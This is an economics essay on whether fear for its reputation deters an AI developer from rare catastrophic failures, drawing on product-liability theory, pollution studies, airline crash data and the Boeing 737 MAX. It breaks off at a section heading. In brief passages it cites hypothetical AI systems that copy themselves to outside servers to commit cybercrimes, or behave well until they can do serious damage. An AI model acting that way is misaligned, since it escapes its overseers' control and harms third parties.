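# How far a developer's reputation can deter rare catastrophic failures of deployed AI

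## How a firm's reputation can make its products safer

A firm's reputation is what buyers, investors, staff and regulators expect of it because of its past conduct. Economists treat a good reputation as an asset because it brings in customers, and the fear of losing it as a reason for firms to keep products safe even where no law compels them. The same reasoning applies to developers, the companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models and sell or release them. A developer whose model does visible harm may lose customers and the profits it expected from them. How well this threat protects against rare and catastrophic failures is an open question.

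A developer that worries about its reputation has a reason to spend money or time on making its model safer. The developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, test it before release, restrict who may use it and for what, monitor how people use it, and withdraw it if something goes wrong. Withdrawal works only while the model runs on servers the developer controls, because the developer cannot recall copies that the public has downloaded. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), a review of what such companies study and why, suggests that a reputation for safety probably helps a company attract talented staff and customers, and that safety work may lower the risk of a large incident ruining that reputation. Major technology companies increasingly promote their safety measures as a selling point, according to *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal article on culpability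 in AI systems.

### Will and ability

A strong motive to prevent failures does not ensure that a developer can prevent them. It may not know how to train a model that never causes a disaster, or it may run every test its staff can think of and still miss the flaw. Vaccine makers are similarly constrained. Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) point out in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* that human biology and the state of scientific knowledge limit the designs they can choose from. The US Congress set up a separate compensation scheme for vaccine injuries partly because it feared that manufacturers could do little in response to the threat of lawsuits. Increasing the threat to a firm in that position adds little safety and may drive a useful product off the market.

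A developer that wants to prevent failures can fund research, which sometimes improves its ability to do so. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people rate a model's answers, began as a safety technique and, as *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* notes, also made AI systems more useful. But research takes time and may fail. Until it succeeds, the threat of lost business can only make a developer use the methods it already has.

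### The repeated-purchase model

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) lists market forces, liability law and regulation as the main outside reasons for firms to invest in safety. Reputation is a market force. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) models its effect without liability law or regulation. In this model, no court enforces a seller's promises, and managers want only to maximise wealth. Before buying a product, buyers can tell only whether it falls below some minimum quality. Afterwards they discover its actual quality and tell one another at no cost. By the next period every buyer knows which firm cheated, and none buys high-quality goods from it again.

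The model's main result is that reputation fails to keep quality high under ordinary competition, even when word spreads among buyers this efficiently. Competition pushes the price down to cost, so a firm loses nothing when its customers leave. It does better by making the cheap version, selling it once at the price of the good one and then leaving the business. Buyers can foresee this, so they refuse to pay more than the minimum-quality product is worth, and the better product never reaches the market.

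A price above cost keeps the firm honest, because the firm earns that margin, called the quality premium, only as long as buyers trust its quality. Klein and Leffler compare the premium to protection money that consumers pay to get what the firm promised them. They trace the idea to Adam Smith, who wrote in 1776 that goldsmiths and jewellers earned high wages because customers entrusted them with precious metals.

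Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, worked out what the premium must be when buyers cannot observe quality before purchase. The derivation is easiest to follow in the working-paper version, Shapiro (1980), *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, where each firm sells one unit per period. Call the cost that a firm saves by cutting quality to the minimum s, and the interest rate per period r. A firm that cuts quality gains s once and then loses its premium in every later period. A payment that arrives every period from the next one onward is worth the payment divided by r today. The firm therefore stays honest if premium ÷ r is at least s, or

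premium ≥ r × s.

Suppose a product costs 100 to make carefully and 80 to make carelessly, so s = 20, and r = 10%. The smallest premium that works is 0.10 × 20 = 2, which makes the price 102. A firm that cheats at this price earns 102 − 80 = 22 in one period and nothing afterwards. A firm that stays honest earns 2 now and 2 in every later period. The later payments are worth 2 ÷ 0.10 = 20 today, so its total is also 22. Cheating would earn more than honesty at a price of 101 and less at 103.

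| Price | Value of staying honest for good | Value of cheating once |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 11 | 21 |
| 102 | 22 | 22 |
| 103 | 33 | 23 |

The 20 that the firm puts at risk is its franchise value, a term common in the study of banking. *Banks with Something to Lose* (Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan, 1996) defines it as the present value of the profits that a firm expects to earn by staying in business. The firm loses these profits if it loses its customers or its licence to operate. A franchise worth 20 can deter a firm from taking a saving of up to 20.

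For an AI developer, s includes both the wages it saves by cutting a test short and the customers it wins by releasing early. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that a company that delays a release for further testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Klein and Leffler add that a cheating firm may also expand its sales while the deception lasts, which raises the gain. They calculate that, at an interest rate of 5%, some premium will still keep the firm honest as long as cheating does not raise output by more than about 20 times what an honest firm would sell. A car factory could never grow that much in one period. An online service might get closer, though it also needs machines to run on.

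Competition does not remove the premium. If a rival promises the same quality at 101, buyers who know the costs can work out that it would gain by cheating at that price, so they don't buy, and rivals can't undercut the price of 102. In Shapiro's version, newcomers can't charge 102 at first because they have no record. They must sell their first unit for 80, the price of the minimum-quality product, while spending 100 to make it well. They lose 20 on that unit and then earn 2 per period, a stream worth 20. Entry therefore just breaks even, and the premium survives because it is the return on the initial loss.

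Klein and Leffler derive the same break-even point in a different way. In their model, firms compete by spending on things that lose their value if customers leave, such as a logo, an expensive sign or advertising, so this spending works like collateral. Production assets can also serve as collateral if the firm cannot resell them. By that logic, the money a developer has spent on training a model is partly collateral too, because a model that nobody trusts is harder to sell than the developer's chips.

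If everyone knows the date of a firm's last sale, no premium is large enough to prevent cheating, because in the last period the firm has no later business to lose. Buyers then expect only minimum quality in that period, so the firm has no reputation to protect in the period before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Reputation can still work if the end date is uncertain. Shapiro also shows that a legal minimum standard makes reputation cheaper to sustain. If even the worst legal product costs 90 to make, cheating saves only 10 and a premium of 1 is enough. The standard hurts buyers who wanted the cheapest product, but those who want quality pay less for it.

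*Trust or Check?* (2026) models an AI market in which a user and a developer interact repeatedly, and the user decides whether to adopt the system and how often to check its output. Regulators can punish a developer for unsafe behaviour, and so can users, by abandoning its system. In the model, stronger punishment makes safe development more attractive in the long run, while weak enforcement lets unsafe strategies persist or even become dominant.

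### The case for relying on markets, and the reply

The best-known argument that these forces work well in practice comes from Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*. Product liability is the legal duty of manufacturers to pay for harm that their products do to customers. Polinsky and Shavell argue that it improves safety only if it makes firms take more care than they already do to protect their sales and comply with regulation. For many widely sold products, they argue, it adds little to safety and costs a lot, since legal expenses average more than a dollar for each dollar that victims receive through the courts.

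Firms can lose much of their business when their products are reported to be unsafe. Tylenol's share of the painkiller market fell from 35% to 5% in 1982 after seven people died from contaminated capsules. Odwalla, a juice maker, lost 90% of its sales in 1996 after bacteria in its products killed one person and made sixty ill. Audi's US car sales dropped by 69% after reports of sudden acceleration, even though a later government study found that the drivers were at fault. Safety can also raise prices and sales. Volvo charges a premium for its cars, and Cirrus became the leading maker of four-seat, single-engine aircraft partly by fitting them with parachutes.

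Polinsky and Shavell expect the pressure to be strongest on widely sold products. The press and regulators watch such products closely, and their makers have more to lose, often sell several product lines and plan far ahead. Leading AI models fit that description well. Polinsky and Shavell also cite research on the effects of liability in the 1970s and 1980s, when product lawsuits multiplied. George Priest found no discernible effect on accident rates in general, and studies of small aircraft, cars and a childhood vaccine found no measurable gain in safety. Small-aircraft makers' liability and defence costs grew about ninefold over the period, but researchers could not link any fall in fatal accidents to the increase.

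Goldberg and Zipursky replied that this was thin evidence for setting aside a body of law. They wrote that the sales collapses were anecdotes and that Polinsky and Shavell never held markets and regulators to the tests they applied to lawsuits. Buyers also learn slowly. Defective Firestone tyres probably caused several hundred deaths over several years before the recall. Markets, regulation and lawsuits also reinforce one another. A lawsuit may uncover a story that newspapers print and a regulator then takes up, so markets might not punish firms as hard if the lawsuits stopped. Goldberg and Zipursky also cite interviews with executives of large firms, which George Eads and Peter Reuter published in 1983. Liability law influenced these firms' design decisions more than regulation or concern for reputation did, though the executives often found its signals hard to interpret.

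Polinsky and Shavell replied to their critics in *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified* (2010). They denied that they had ever proposed ending liability for all widely sold products. They noted that their critics accepted their central point, that only the safety that liability adds counts, and had cited no study in which liability reduced product accidents. They agreed that lawsuits bring dangers to light, but argued that somebody would probably have noticed the dangers of a widely sold product anyway.

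The studies seem too few and too crude to settle what liability adds, but the exchange is more informative about reputation. The Tylenol, Odwalla and Audi episodes establish that buyers punish a firm after a visible failure. To show deterrence, they would also have to establish that the prospect of punishment had made those firms careful beforehand, and they don't. The punishment can also be short. Tylenol, with new packaging and free coupons, was back to 24% of the market by December of the same year. Polinsky and Shavell rest their case on markets and regulation together, in heavily regulated industries such as cars, drugs and aircraft, and never claim that reputation is enough by itself. They also concede that sales may fall little or not at all when harm is infrequent, hard to trace, concealed or takes many years to appear.

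### What the model assumes

That concession bears on the repeated-purchase model's first requirement, that buyers see failures soon. Klein and Leffler assume that everyone knows of a failure by the next purchase. Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, had already found that reputation can work only imperfectly because it rewards quality with a lag, and that a longer lag raises the premium a firm needs. AI users are poorly placed to shorten this lag by inspecting the product themselves. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* compares them to airline passengers, who cannot evaluate aviation software, and warns that waiting for failures to reveal which systems are unsafe leaves customers and the public exposed in the meantime.

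Buyers must also know whose product failed. Klein and Leffler note that where buyers cannot tell firms apart, a bad product reduces sales across the industry, and the firm that made it bears only part of the loss. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies this point to advanced AI. Customers can judge the reputation of a firm or an industry more easily than the quality of a single product, and when companies share a reputation, careless ones can benefit from the higher standards of the others. The problem is worse where a business builds its service on another company's model and users never learn whose model it is.

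The model also assumes that the people harmed are the firm's customers. Harm to third parties, who are neither customers nor owners of the firm, breaks the link between damage and lost sales. Polinsky and Shavell write that a pizza parlour loses business if its pizzas poison customers, but probably not if its delivery cars hit pedestrians. Exxon's revenue rose from $22.2 billion to $23.6 billion in the quarter after its tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in 1989. Polinsky and Shavell consider the case for liability stronger when the victims are strangers, because market forces give firms no reason to prevent such harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that many potential harms from AI would fall on third parties, and describes the result as a typical market failure. Investors, staff or regulators may still turn against a firm that hurts outsiders, but the model does not include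 their reaction.

For reputation to work, buyers must also be able to leave. Klein and Leffler assume that customers choose freely among many identical sellers, so a customer loses nothing by switching. With few suppliers, or with software that a business has built into its daily work, a customer may stay with a firm it no longer trusts. Klein and Leffler also assume that a disgraced firm cannot start again under a new name. *Tempting the Agent* (2026), a study of markets for AI agents, builds on older findings that reputation has less effect where it is easy to take on a new identity. A small company that rents another firm's model could start again under a new name in a week, while a developer with large data centres and well-known founders would struggle to do so.

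## How much of a disaster's cost a firm can be made to bear

In the repeated-purchase model, a firm that cuts quality loses its customers one period later. If a flaw does harm only once in many years, the firm keeps collecting both its premium and its savings until somebody discovers the flaw. Harm can also be so large that the firm loses far less than its victims do, even if it loses its whole business. The delay and the limit on the firm's losses can be used to estimate roughly how much of a disaster's cost the firm bears.

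### Rare failures

Suppose that a careless firm saves s in every period, and that buyers find it out with probability π per period. Once they do, it loses its premium in every later period. With r as the interest rate, its expected loss is π × premium ÷ r, and it stays careful if this is at least as large as the saving. It therefore needs

premium ≥ (r ÷ π) × s.

In the earlier example, with s at 20 and r at 10%, a premium of 2 was enough because buyers always discovered carelessness by the next period. If they discover it with only 1% probability, the premium must be 200, which raises the price from 102 to 300. The franchise value at risk must grow from 20 to 2,000. If the careful version is worth only 250 to buyers, no price can both attract them and keep the firm careful.

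The formula overstates the effect of reputation because it assumes that careful firms never have disasters. Suppose a careless firm has a disaster with probability 1% per period and a careful one with probability 0.5%, and that customers leave after any disaster. Care then lowers the chance of losing the business by only half a percentage point per period. The careful firm also expects to lose its customers eventually through bad luck, so its future premiums are worth only premium ÷ 10.5%. The premium needed to keep it careful is 20 × 0.105 ÷ 0.005 = 420. This is closer to the position of AI developers, who cannot rule out failures.

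Buyers might try to avoid the problem by looking at a firm's record. If a product fails with probability p on each use, and the uses are independent, the chance of n uses in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians conventionally rule out a value of p if it would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The borderline value solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, or n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so a clean record of n uses rules out values of p above about 3/n.

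A thousand uses without a failure rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3 in 1,000. A product that fails once in 1,000 uses on average would still have a 37% chance of producing that record. A hundred million conversations provide much stronger evidence about an AI service, as long as the failure can happen in any single conversation and somebody would notice it. For a disaster that depends on how the whole system behaves over a year, each year counts as one trial. Ten years without a disaster rule out only annual probabilities above 26%, and ruling out those above 1% would take about 300 years. A developer that releases a new model every few months also has to restart part of its record each time, because the new model may fail in ways the old one did not.

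*Reputation for Quality* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2013) models the incentives of a firm that can invest or disinvest in the quality of its product, and defines the firm's reputation as the market's belief about that quality. The working-paper version (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2009) includes the case in which buyers learn about quality only from breakdowns. Only bad products break down, b times a year on average, so a single breakdown convinces everyone that the product is bad. Quality lasts until the product becomes obsolete, which happens g times a year on average, and the successor is good only if the firm is investing at that moment.

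If a good product is worth 1 per year to buyers and investment costs c per year, the firm can have a reason to invest only if

c < g × b × (1 − c) ÷ (r × (r + g + b)).

The right-hand side shrinks towards zero as breakdowns become rare. With an interest rate of 10% and one change of product a year, a firm whose bad products break down once a year will invest up to 83% of a good product's value. The limit falls to 8% if they break down once a century, and to 0.9% if they break down once in a thousand years. In all three cases, society would gain from the investment at any cost up to 91% of that value. A bad product costs buyers the same on average in each case, so rarer breakdowns are correspondingly worse, and the firm's incentive to invest has almost disappeared by the time they are catastrophic.

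In the model, when buyers learn from breakdowns, the firm with the best reputation has the strongest reason to invest because it has the most to lose. A firm that has already had a breakdown may stop investing. Buyers expect it to be careless and pay less, so it gains nothing by being careful. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn cite a study of eBay that fits this pattern, in which sellers who received one negative review became more likely to receive others and to leave the site. Punishing a developer after a disaster could thus leave it with little reason to look after an AI model that is still in use.

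The advantage of a good reputation also depends on a breakdown proving that a product is bad. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn find that if good products occasionally break down too, a firm with a near-perfect reputation tends to stop investing in quality, because buyers are so sure of its quality that they attribute a failure to bad luck.

### Harm larger than the firm

Even a failure that everyone notices at once can cost a firm no more than it has. Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof if its assets are smaller than the damages a court could order it to pay. According to Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, such a firm treats any liability above its assets as equal to its assets. Shavell's example is an electric utility with assets of $100 million that is considering a nuclear power station. An accident there could do billions of dollars of damage, but the utility takes into account a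 loss of only $100 million.

In Shavell's model, a firm chooses how much care to take, and more care makes an accident less likely. Suppose that the probability of an accident in a given year is 0.01 ÷ (1 + x), where x is the firm's spending on care in millions of dollars, and that an accident does $10 billion of harm. The best choice for society minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm:

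x + 10,000 × 0.01 ÷ (1 + x) = x + 100 ÷ (1 + x).

The minimum is at x = 9, so the firm spends $9 million. The probability of an accident is then 0.1%, and the expected harm is $10 million a year. Suppose instead that the firm has only $2.5 billion and is under strict liability, a legal duty to pay for any harm it causes, whether or not it was careless. It will minimise x + 25 ÷ (1 + x), which is lowest at x = 4. The firm saves $5 million on care, but the probability of an accident doubles to 0.2% and expected harm rises by $10 million a year. A firm with $100 million or less would spend nothing on care, and its probability of an accident would be 1%.

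The shortage of assets also affects which projects firms take on. With $2.5 billion at stake, the firm expects to spend $4 million a year on care and lose $5 million a year to accidents, so it will go ahead with any project that brings in more than $9 million a year. Including uncompensated losses, the full cost is $24 million a year, so a project that brings in $15 million makes money for its owners but leaves society worse off. Shavell notes that safety rules do not solve this second problem, because a firm that follows them still does not pay for the remaining harm. Such a firm also has little reason to buy insurance, since most of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on other people.

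The problem is smaller under the negligence rule, which makes a firm pay only if it took less care than the law requires. A firm that spends the full $9 million is then free from liability. In this example, every firm with more than $2.5 billion would spend it, even though its assets might be only a little over a quarter of the harm. This works only if courts can say how much care is enough, and Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, doubts they can for advanced AI. Negligence cases depend on whether a developer adopted well-established precautions, and Weil argues that these may not be good enough. Courts also don't usually ask whether the developer should have released the model at all.

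A well-known complication in the theory is that a firm that expects to go bankrupt pays for care partly with money its victims would otherwise collect. This makes care cheaper for the firm, which in theory might even take too much. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* traces this point to a 1990 paper by Randolph Beard and cites Shavell's answer that the effect matters less the rarer the accident. For rare catastrophes it hardly matters. In the example above, it lowers the effective cost of care by about 0.2%.

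### Evidence from oil wells and chemical plants

Most of the field evidence comes from pollution. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) studied dangers such as toxic substances at work, which can cause disease many years after exposure. Large damages give a firm a strong reason to avoid paying, and the long delay gives it many opportunities to do so, such as handing the dangerous work to a small separate company with few assets. In US data from 1967 to 1980, when liability law was changing, they linked the new rules to substantial changes in the rate at which small corporations entered risky industries.

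*Accidents Waiting to Happen*, a later study that compared accidental pollution releases across US states and over time, supports only part of this account. Small firms may have specialised in riskier processes, but their number had not necessarily grown. Strict liability made releases less frequent and less severe overall. A firm partly beyond the law's reach seems to have a weaker incentive to prevent accidents, but still has some.

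The clearest test is a 2001 Texas law that made oil and gas producers buy cover for environmental damage they could not pay for themselves. It applied to each firm when it renewed its annual licence, starting in March 2002. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) used the law to measure how firms had behaved while bankruptcy still protected them. Four out of five of these firms had yearly revenue below about $1.05 million. Many left the industry once they had to pay for their risks in advance. Among firms that had been producing since before 1997, Boomhower estimates that 15% left in the year the rule took effect, up from 9% the year before. The share was 28% in the smallest fifth of firms and stayed at 7% in the largest fifth.

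Damage to the environment fell as well. Firms that closed left 65% fewer orphan wells (unplugged wells whose owners have disappeared) per lease they had operated. Violations of water-protection rules fell by 25%. *Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, attributes the improvement to small drillers and reports no meaningful change among large ones. Blowouts, in which a well erupts out of control, fell by 69% relative to the number of active drilling rigs. Boomhower estimates a smaller drop of 51% when using neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison, and this is probably the safer figure.

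These results fit Shavell's model closely, including the difference between small and large firms. They do not separate the effect of greater care from the effect of the worst operators leaving, and both seem to have played a part. The law also did not solve the problem permanently. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that nearly 8,900 wells in the state had no established owner because the company was bankrupt or no longer existed.

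Large companies can get similar protection by placing risky work in a subsidiary, since a parent does not normally have to pay its subsidiary's debts. The US Supreme Court strengthened this protection in 1998 in *United States v. Bestfoods*, a case about who must pay to clean up toxic sites when a subsidiary is insolvent. Before the ruling, courts in some regions held parents liable if they controlled the subsidiary or merely could have, while courts elsewhere already applied a narrower test. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in the two kinds of region, using a sample of 6,953 parent companies.

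Toxic ground pollution rose by 5% to 9% in the five years after the ruling at plants whose parent companies had gained protection from liability. Akey and Appel found no change in output or employment at these plants, but the plants made 15% to 17% fewer adjustments to their production processes to reduce pollution. The effect was concentrated in subsidiaries that were already short of money, where a parent's liability matters most. A newer study reported by the Strategic Management Society found that one more layer in a company's structure was associated with 39% more toxic emissions, although more hazardous businesses may choose to have more layers.

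The increase in pollution that Akey and Appel found was particularly strong at plants whose parent companies were listed on the stock market. These are presumably the best-known firms, yet fear of a scandal did not make up for the weaker legal threat. Managers' pay may be part of the explanation, since the increase came from firms whose executives gain when the share price becomes more volatile. Reputation would be a weak deterrent to this kind of pollution in any case, because it harms neighbours more than customers and takes years to come to light.

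Leading AI developers are far larger than Texas drillers, so the percentages for drillers should not be applied to them. In Shavell's model, a firm of any size has an incentive to take care that depends on the ratio of its assets to the harm it could cause. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* notes that for firms with considerable assets, the problem arises only with large catastrophes.

### The share of harm borne

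A firm can escape part of the cost of a disaster because nobody traces the harm to its product, because enough customers stay, because discovery comes late, or because the firm is worth less than the damage. One formula combines the four:

share of harm borne = (a × λ × V) ÷ (H × (1 + r)^T).

Here a is the chance of attribution, meaning that someone establishes which firm's product caused the harm. V is the firm's value, λ is the share of that value it loses if people blame it, and H is the harm measured in money. The detection lag T is the number of years between the harmful choice and its public discovery. The interest rate r is included because later losses weigh less in a decision made today.

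Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion causes a disaster that does $10 trillion of harm. There is an 80% chance that the disaster is attributed to the developer, which would then lose half its value. Discovery takes three years, and the interest rate is 10%. These inputs are all illustrative. The developer's expected loss is 0.8 × 0.5 × $1 trillion ÷ 1.1³, or about $300 billion, which is 3% of the harm. With the same inputs, its expected loss from an accident that does $100 billion of harm would be about three times the harm.

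| Harm done | Share of harm borne | Share if the firm were sure to lose its whole value at once |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 300% | 1,000% |
| $300 billion | 100% | 333% |
| $1 trillion | 30% | 100% |
| $10 trillion | 3% | 10% |

Better detection and attribution raise the share, but only up to V ÷ H, which is 10% for the $10 trillion disaster. A detection lag of ten years instead of three would cut the share from 3% to 1.5%. The formula assumes the harm occurs at the time of the harmful choice. If the harm comes years later, its present value is smaller too, and the lag matters less.

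Putting the formula into Shavell's model shows how a share of 3% would affect a developer's safety spending. If the relation between spending and accidents stays the same but the accident does $10 trillion of harm, the best spending on care is about $315 million a year. A developer that expects an accident to cost it $300 billion spends about $54 million, which makes a disaster nearly six times as likely. These numbers depend on an invented curve. On any curve where more spending makes accidents less likely, the developer will still spend too little, though the size of the gap may differ a great deal.

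Suppose that testing costs $1 billion a year and lowers the annual probability of the $10 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. It prevents $10 billion of expected harm a year, so it is well worth doing. But the developer's own expected loss falls by only $300 million, less than the tests cost, so on financial grounds it would skip them. It would probably never find out that this was a mistake, because the disaster is so rare that most developers that skipped the tests would not see one for decades.

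At the other end of the table, reputation can over-deter. A developer that stands to lose three times the harm it does has reason to spend more on prevention than the prevention is worth, or to hold back a useful product. Buyers do not carefully match punishment to fault; Audi's sales collapsed after accidents that were the drivers' fault. The 300% figure probably overstates the danger, though, because it assumes that a $100 billion accident destroys as much of the firm's value as one a hundred times larger. If the smaller accident cost the developer a tenth of its value instead of half, its loss would equal 60% of the harm.

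The value of λ also depends on who is harmed. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* gives two examples of AI catastrophes. In one, a company uses another firm's coding agent, which introduces a bug into a widely used platform and shuts down many systems. In the other, a model still in testing copies itself to outside servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone stops it. The first disaster harms customers, who may leave, while the victims of the second may never have bought anything from the developer. The paper also reviews models of competition and reports that reputation does less for safety when an industry has more firms or more similar products, which leaves each firm with less profit to lose.

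### Why the firm's value is the ceiling

Fines and damages can add to the owners' losses from lost business only until the firm's value is gone. Shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose no more than their shares are worth. Suppose the $1 trillion developer consists of $200 billion in cash and equipment and $800 billion in expected future profits. If all its customers leave, the $800 billion disappears, and courts can distribute only the remaining $200 billion. If the customers stay, the firm can also pay damages from its future profits, so courts can take much more. Its owners lose at most $1 trillion either way. Liability is still useful below that limit because it can take value from a firm that has kept its customers. Above the limit, a larger fine does not increase the owners' loss, and Shavell suggests criminal penalties for people who would not take care if only their assets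 were at stake.

Future profits can also restrain a firm that has little for a court to seize. A software company may rent its offices and computers and still be worth billions, because investors expect people to go on buying its product. If the firm with $2.5 billion in Shavell's model also had future profits worth $7.5 billion that it would lose after an accident, it would have $10 billion at stake and would choose the full $9 million of care even under strict liability. A developer's bank balance is therefore a poor guide to how careful it will be. The restraint fails if the company can go through bankruptcy and keep serving the same customers for the same owners. It also weakens as a firm approaches failure, because a firm with almost nothing left to lose may prefer to gamble.

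Once a disaster is large enough to ruin the developer, its owners have no financial reason to care how much larger it gets. Weil makes this point about an AI system that kills a million people, since the damages would bankrupt the company and exceed any plausible insurance policy. This can also lead the developer to choose the wrong safeguard. Suppose one safeguard lowers the yearly chance of a $300 billion accident by 0.2 percentage points, while another lowers the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by 0.1 points. If the developer expects to lose $300 billion in either case, the first safeguard is worth $600 million a year to it and the second $300 million, so it will choose the first if it can afford only one. The first is also worth $600 million a year to society, but the second is worth $10 billion.

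A harm that destroyed the economy would go unpunished. There would be no customers to take their business elsewhere, no investors to sell their shares and, as Weil points out, nobody to sue over human extinction. Like a firm that knows the date of its last sale, the developer would have no later business at stake. Its owners and staff would suffer with everyone else, which gives them a strong personal reason to be careful, but this is self-preservation, and a company with no reputation would have the same motive. It is also a weaker check on any single firm than it looks. If a rival may cause the same disaster anyway, a developer's caution removes only part of the danger to its staff, while the developer bears the full loss of the business it gives up.

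Punishment for such a disaster would have to come before it happens. Weil proposes punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victims' losses, for smaller accidents that reveal a risk of much larger ones. Customers and investors could do something similar by abandoning a developer after a near miss, but they have less reason to do so than a court because most of the larger harm would fall on other people. Both kinds of penalty also depend on how many near misses occur. Weil calculates that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable harm, but with ten they can cover only up to ten times that amount. An AI system that behaved well until it had the opportunity to do serious damage might cause no near misses.

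## Boeing 737 MAX and CrowdStrike: visible failures and customers who could not easily leave

Airline crashes meet most of the conditions under which reputation should work well, so they are a strong test of whether the fear of losing customers makes firms careful. News of a crash spreads within hours, everyone knows which airline was flying, most of the dead are its customers, and passengers can often choose another carrier. Investigators then publish the cause. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong et al., 2026) names aviation as an industry where mandatory disclosure, independent audits and incident reports keep information reliable in a way that private incentives do not.

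### What a crash costs an airline

Economists have measured the cost with event studies, which estimate how far a share price moved on some news beyond what the market as a whole explains. They first work out how the share usually moves with the market, and then compute

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return),

where α is the share's usual drift and β its usual sensitivity to the market. If β is 1.5, α is zero, and the share falls 2% on a day when the market rises 1%, the abnormal return is −3.5%.

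*Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (Borenstein and Zimmerman, 1988) applied this method to 74 crashes of US airlines between 1960 and 1985. Airlines insure against most of the direct costs of a crash but cannot insure against passengers staying away, so the study also compared each airline's traffic after a crash with a forecast of its traffic without the crash. Crashes had little or no effect on demand before 1978, when the US government stopped controlling fares and routes, and there was only weak evidence of an effect after that. Share prices fell by about 1% on average, a loss that was statistically significant but small compared with the total cost of a crash to society.

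Moses and Savage, in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, put the average fall in share value in the study at $4.5 million, while another economist, Nancy Rose, gives about $12 million in 1990 dollars. If a crash kills 100 people and each life is valued at $2 million, roughly the value economists used at the time, the airline's owners lose the equivalent of between 2% and 6% of the harm. Moses and Savage estimate the temporary loss of demand at about 15% of one month's revenue, or $40 million for an average jet airline. That is much more than the fall in share value, but it is revenue rather than profit, and it covers only crashes after deregulation, whereas the share-price average covers the whole period.

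The average also mixes crashes that an airline caused with crashes that it could not have prevented. Mitchell and Maloney (1989), in *Crisis in the Cockpit?*, separated the two. When investigators blamed the airline, for pilot error for example, its shares fell by somewhat more than 2%. They found no significant fall after other crashes. Higher insurance premiums explained a little under half of the loss at the airlines at fault. The rest is a reputational penalty, the fall in value that a firm's direct costs do not explain.

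Scheraga and Ornstein, in *Market forces and airline safety*, disagree that such losses motivate safety. They attribute the large price movements after accidents to the use of airline shares as short-term investments. This is hard to reconcile with Mitchell and Maloney's result, since short-term traders would have little reason to treat airlines differently according to fault. Investors do seem to distinguish careless airlines from unlucky ones, but the careless ones don't lose much share value.

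Aircraft manufacturers lose more from a design fault because it may be present in every aircraft of the same type. Chalk (1987), in *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety*, found that they lost an average of $21.3 million after fatal crashes that raised doubts about the aircraft's structure, and concluded that lawsuits and regulation could not explain all of the loss. Boeing's losses from the 737 MAX three decades later were about a thousand times as large.

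### The 737 MAX

In 2011 Boeing decided to fit larger, more efficient engines to its 737, a short-haul aircraft that first flew in 1967. Airbus, its only serious rival in large passenger jets, had launched an A320 with new engines the year before and was winning orders from Boeing's customers. The 737's new engines sat higher and further forward, which could push the nose up when the aircraft was already climbing steeply. Boeing therefore added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that tilted the horizontal tail to bring the nose down.

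MCAS read the aircraft's angle from only one of the two sensors on the nose. If that sensor wrongly indicated a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down, and did so again a few seconds after the pilots corrected it. During development, Boeing increased the tail movement per activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. It left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agreed that pilots who already flew the 737 needed only a short computer course, with no simulator training.

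A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A false sensor reading had repeatedly triggered MCAS. Within two weeks Boeing had told airlines that the system existed and reminded pilots of the procedure for switching off the tail motor. It also began work on a software fix, but the aircraft kept flying. In public statements, Boeing pointed to the airline's maintenance and crew, and the investigation later found faults in both.

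Boeing's shares fell by 6.6% on the day of the crash. By March 1, 2019 they had risen to a record of about $440, up from $359 before the crash. Investors evidently expected it to cost Boeing almost nothing. Nine days later an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after another false reading, killing 157 people and bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346. The shares dropped by 11% in two trading days, reducing Boeing's market value by about $27 billion. China grounded the aircraft first, and the US followed on March 13 with a ban that lasted until November 2020.

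In December 2018, between the two crashes, FAA staff estimated that without a fix the MAX might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of a fleet of some 4,800 aircraft. If such a fleet flies for 45 years, that is one crash per 14,400 aircraft-years. The 300 or so aircraft in service flew roughly 110 aircraft-years between the two crashes, so the estimate implies a chance of just under 1% of a second crash in that time. Even if a second crash meant a $20 billion loss, the expected loss was only about $150 million, far less than the cost of parking every MAX for months.

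A cruder calculation would have been more alarming. The fleet had flown only about 150 aircraft-years when the first crash happened, and at that rate a second crash within the next 110 aircraft-years was about as likely as not. One crash is a poor basis for an estimate, and there was reason to expect a lower rate now that pilots knew about MCAS. But the FAA's estimate assumed that almost every crew would react correctly, which the crew in the first crash had not done.

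### Why the expected loss did not prevent the design

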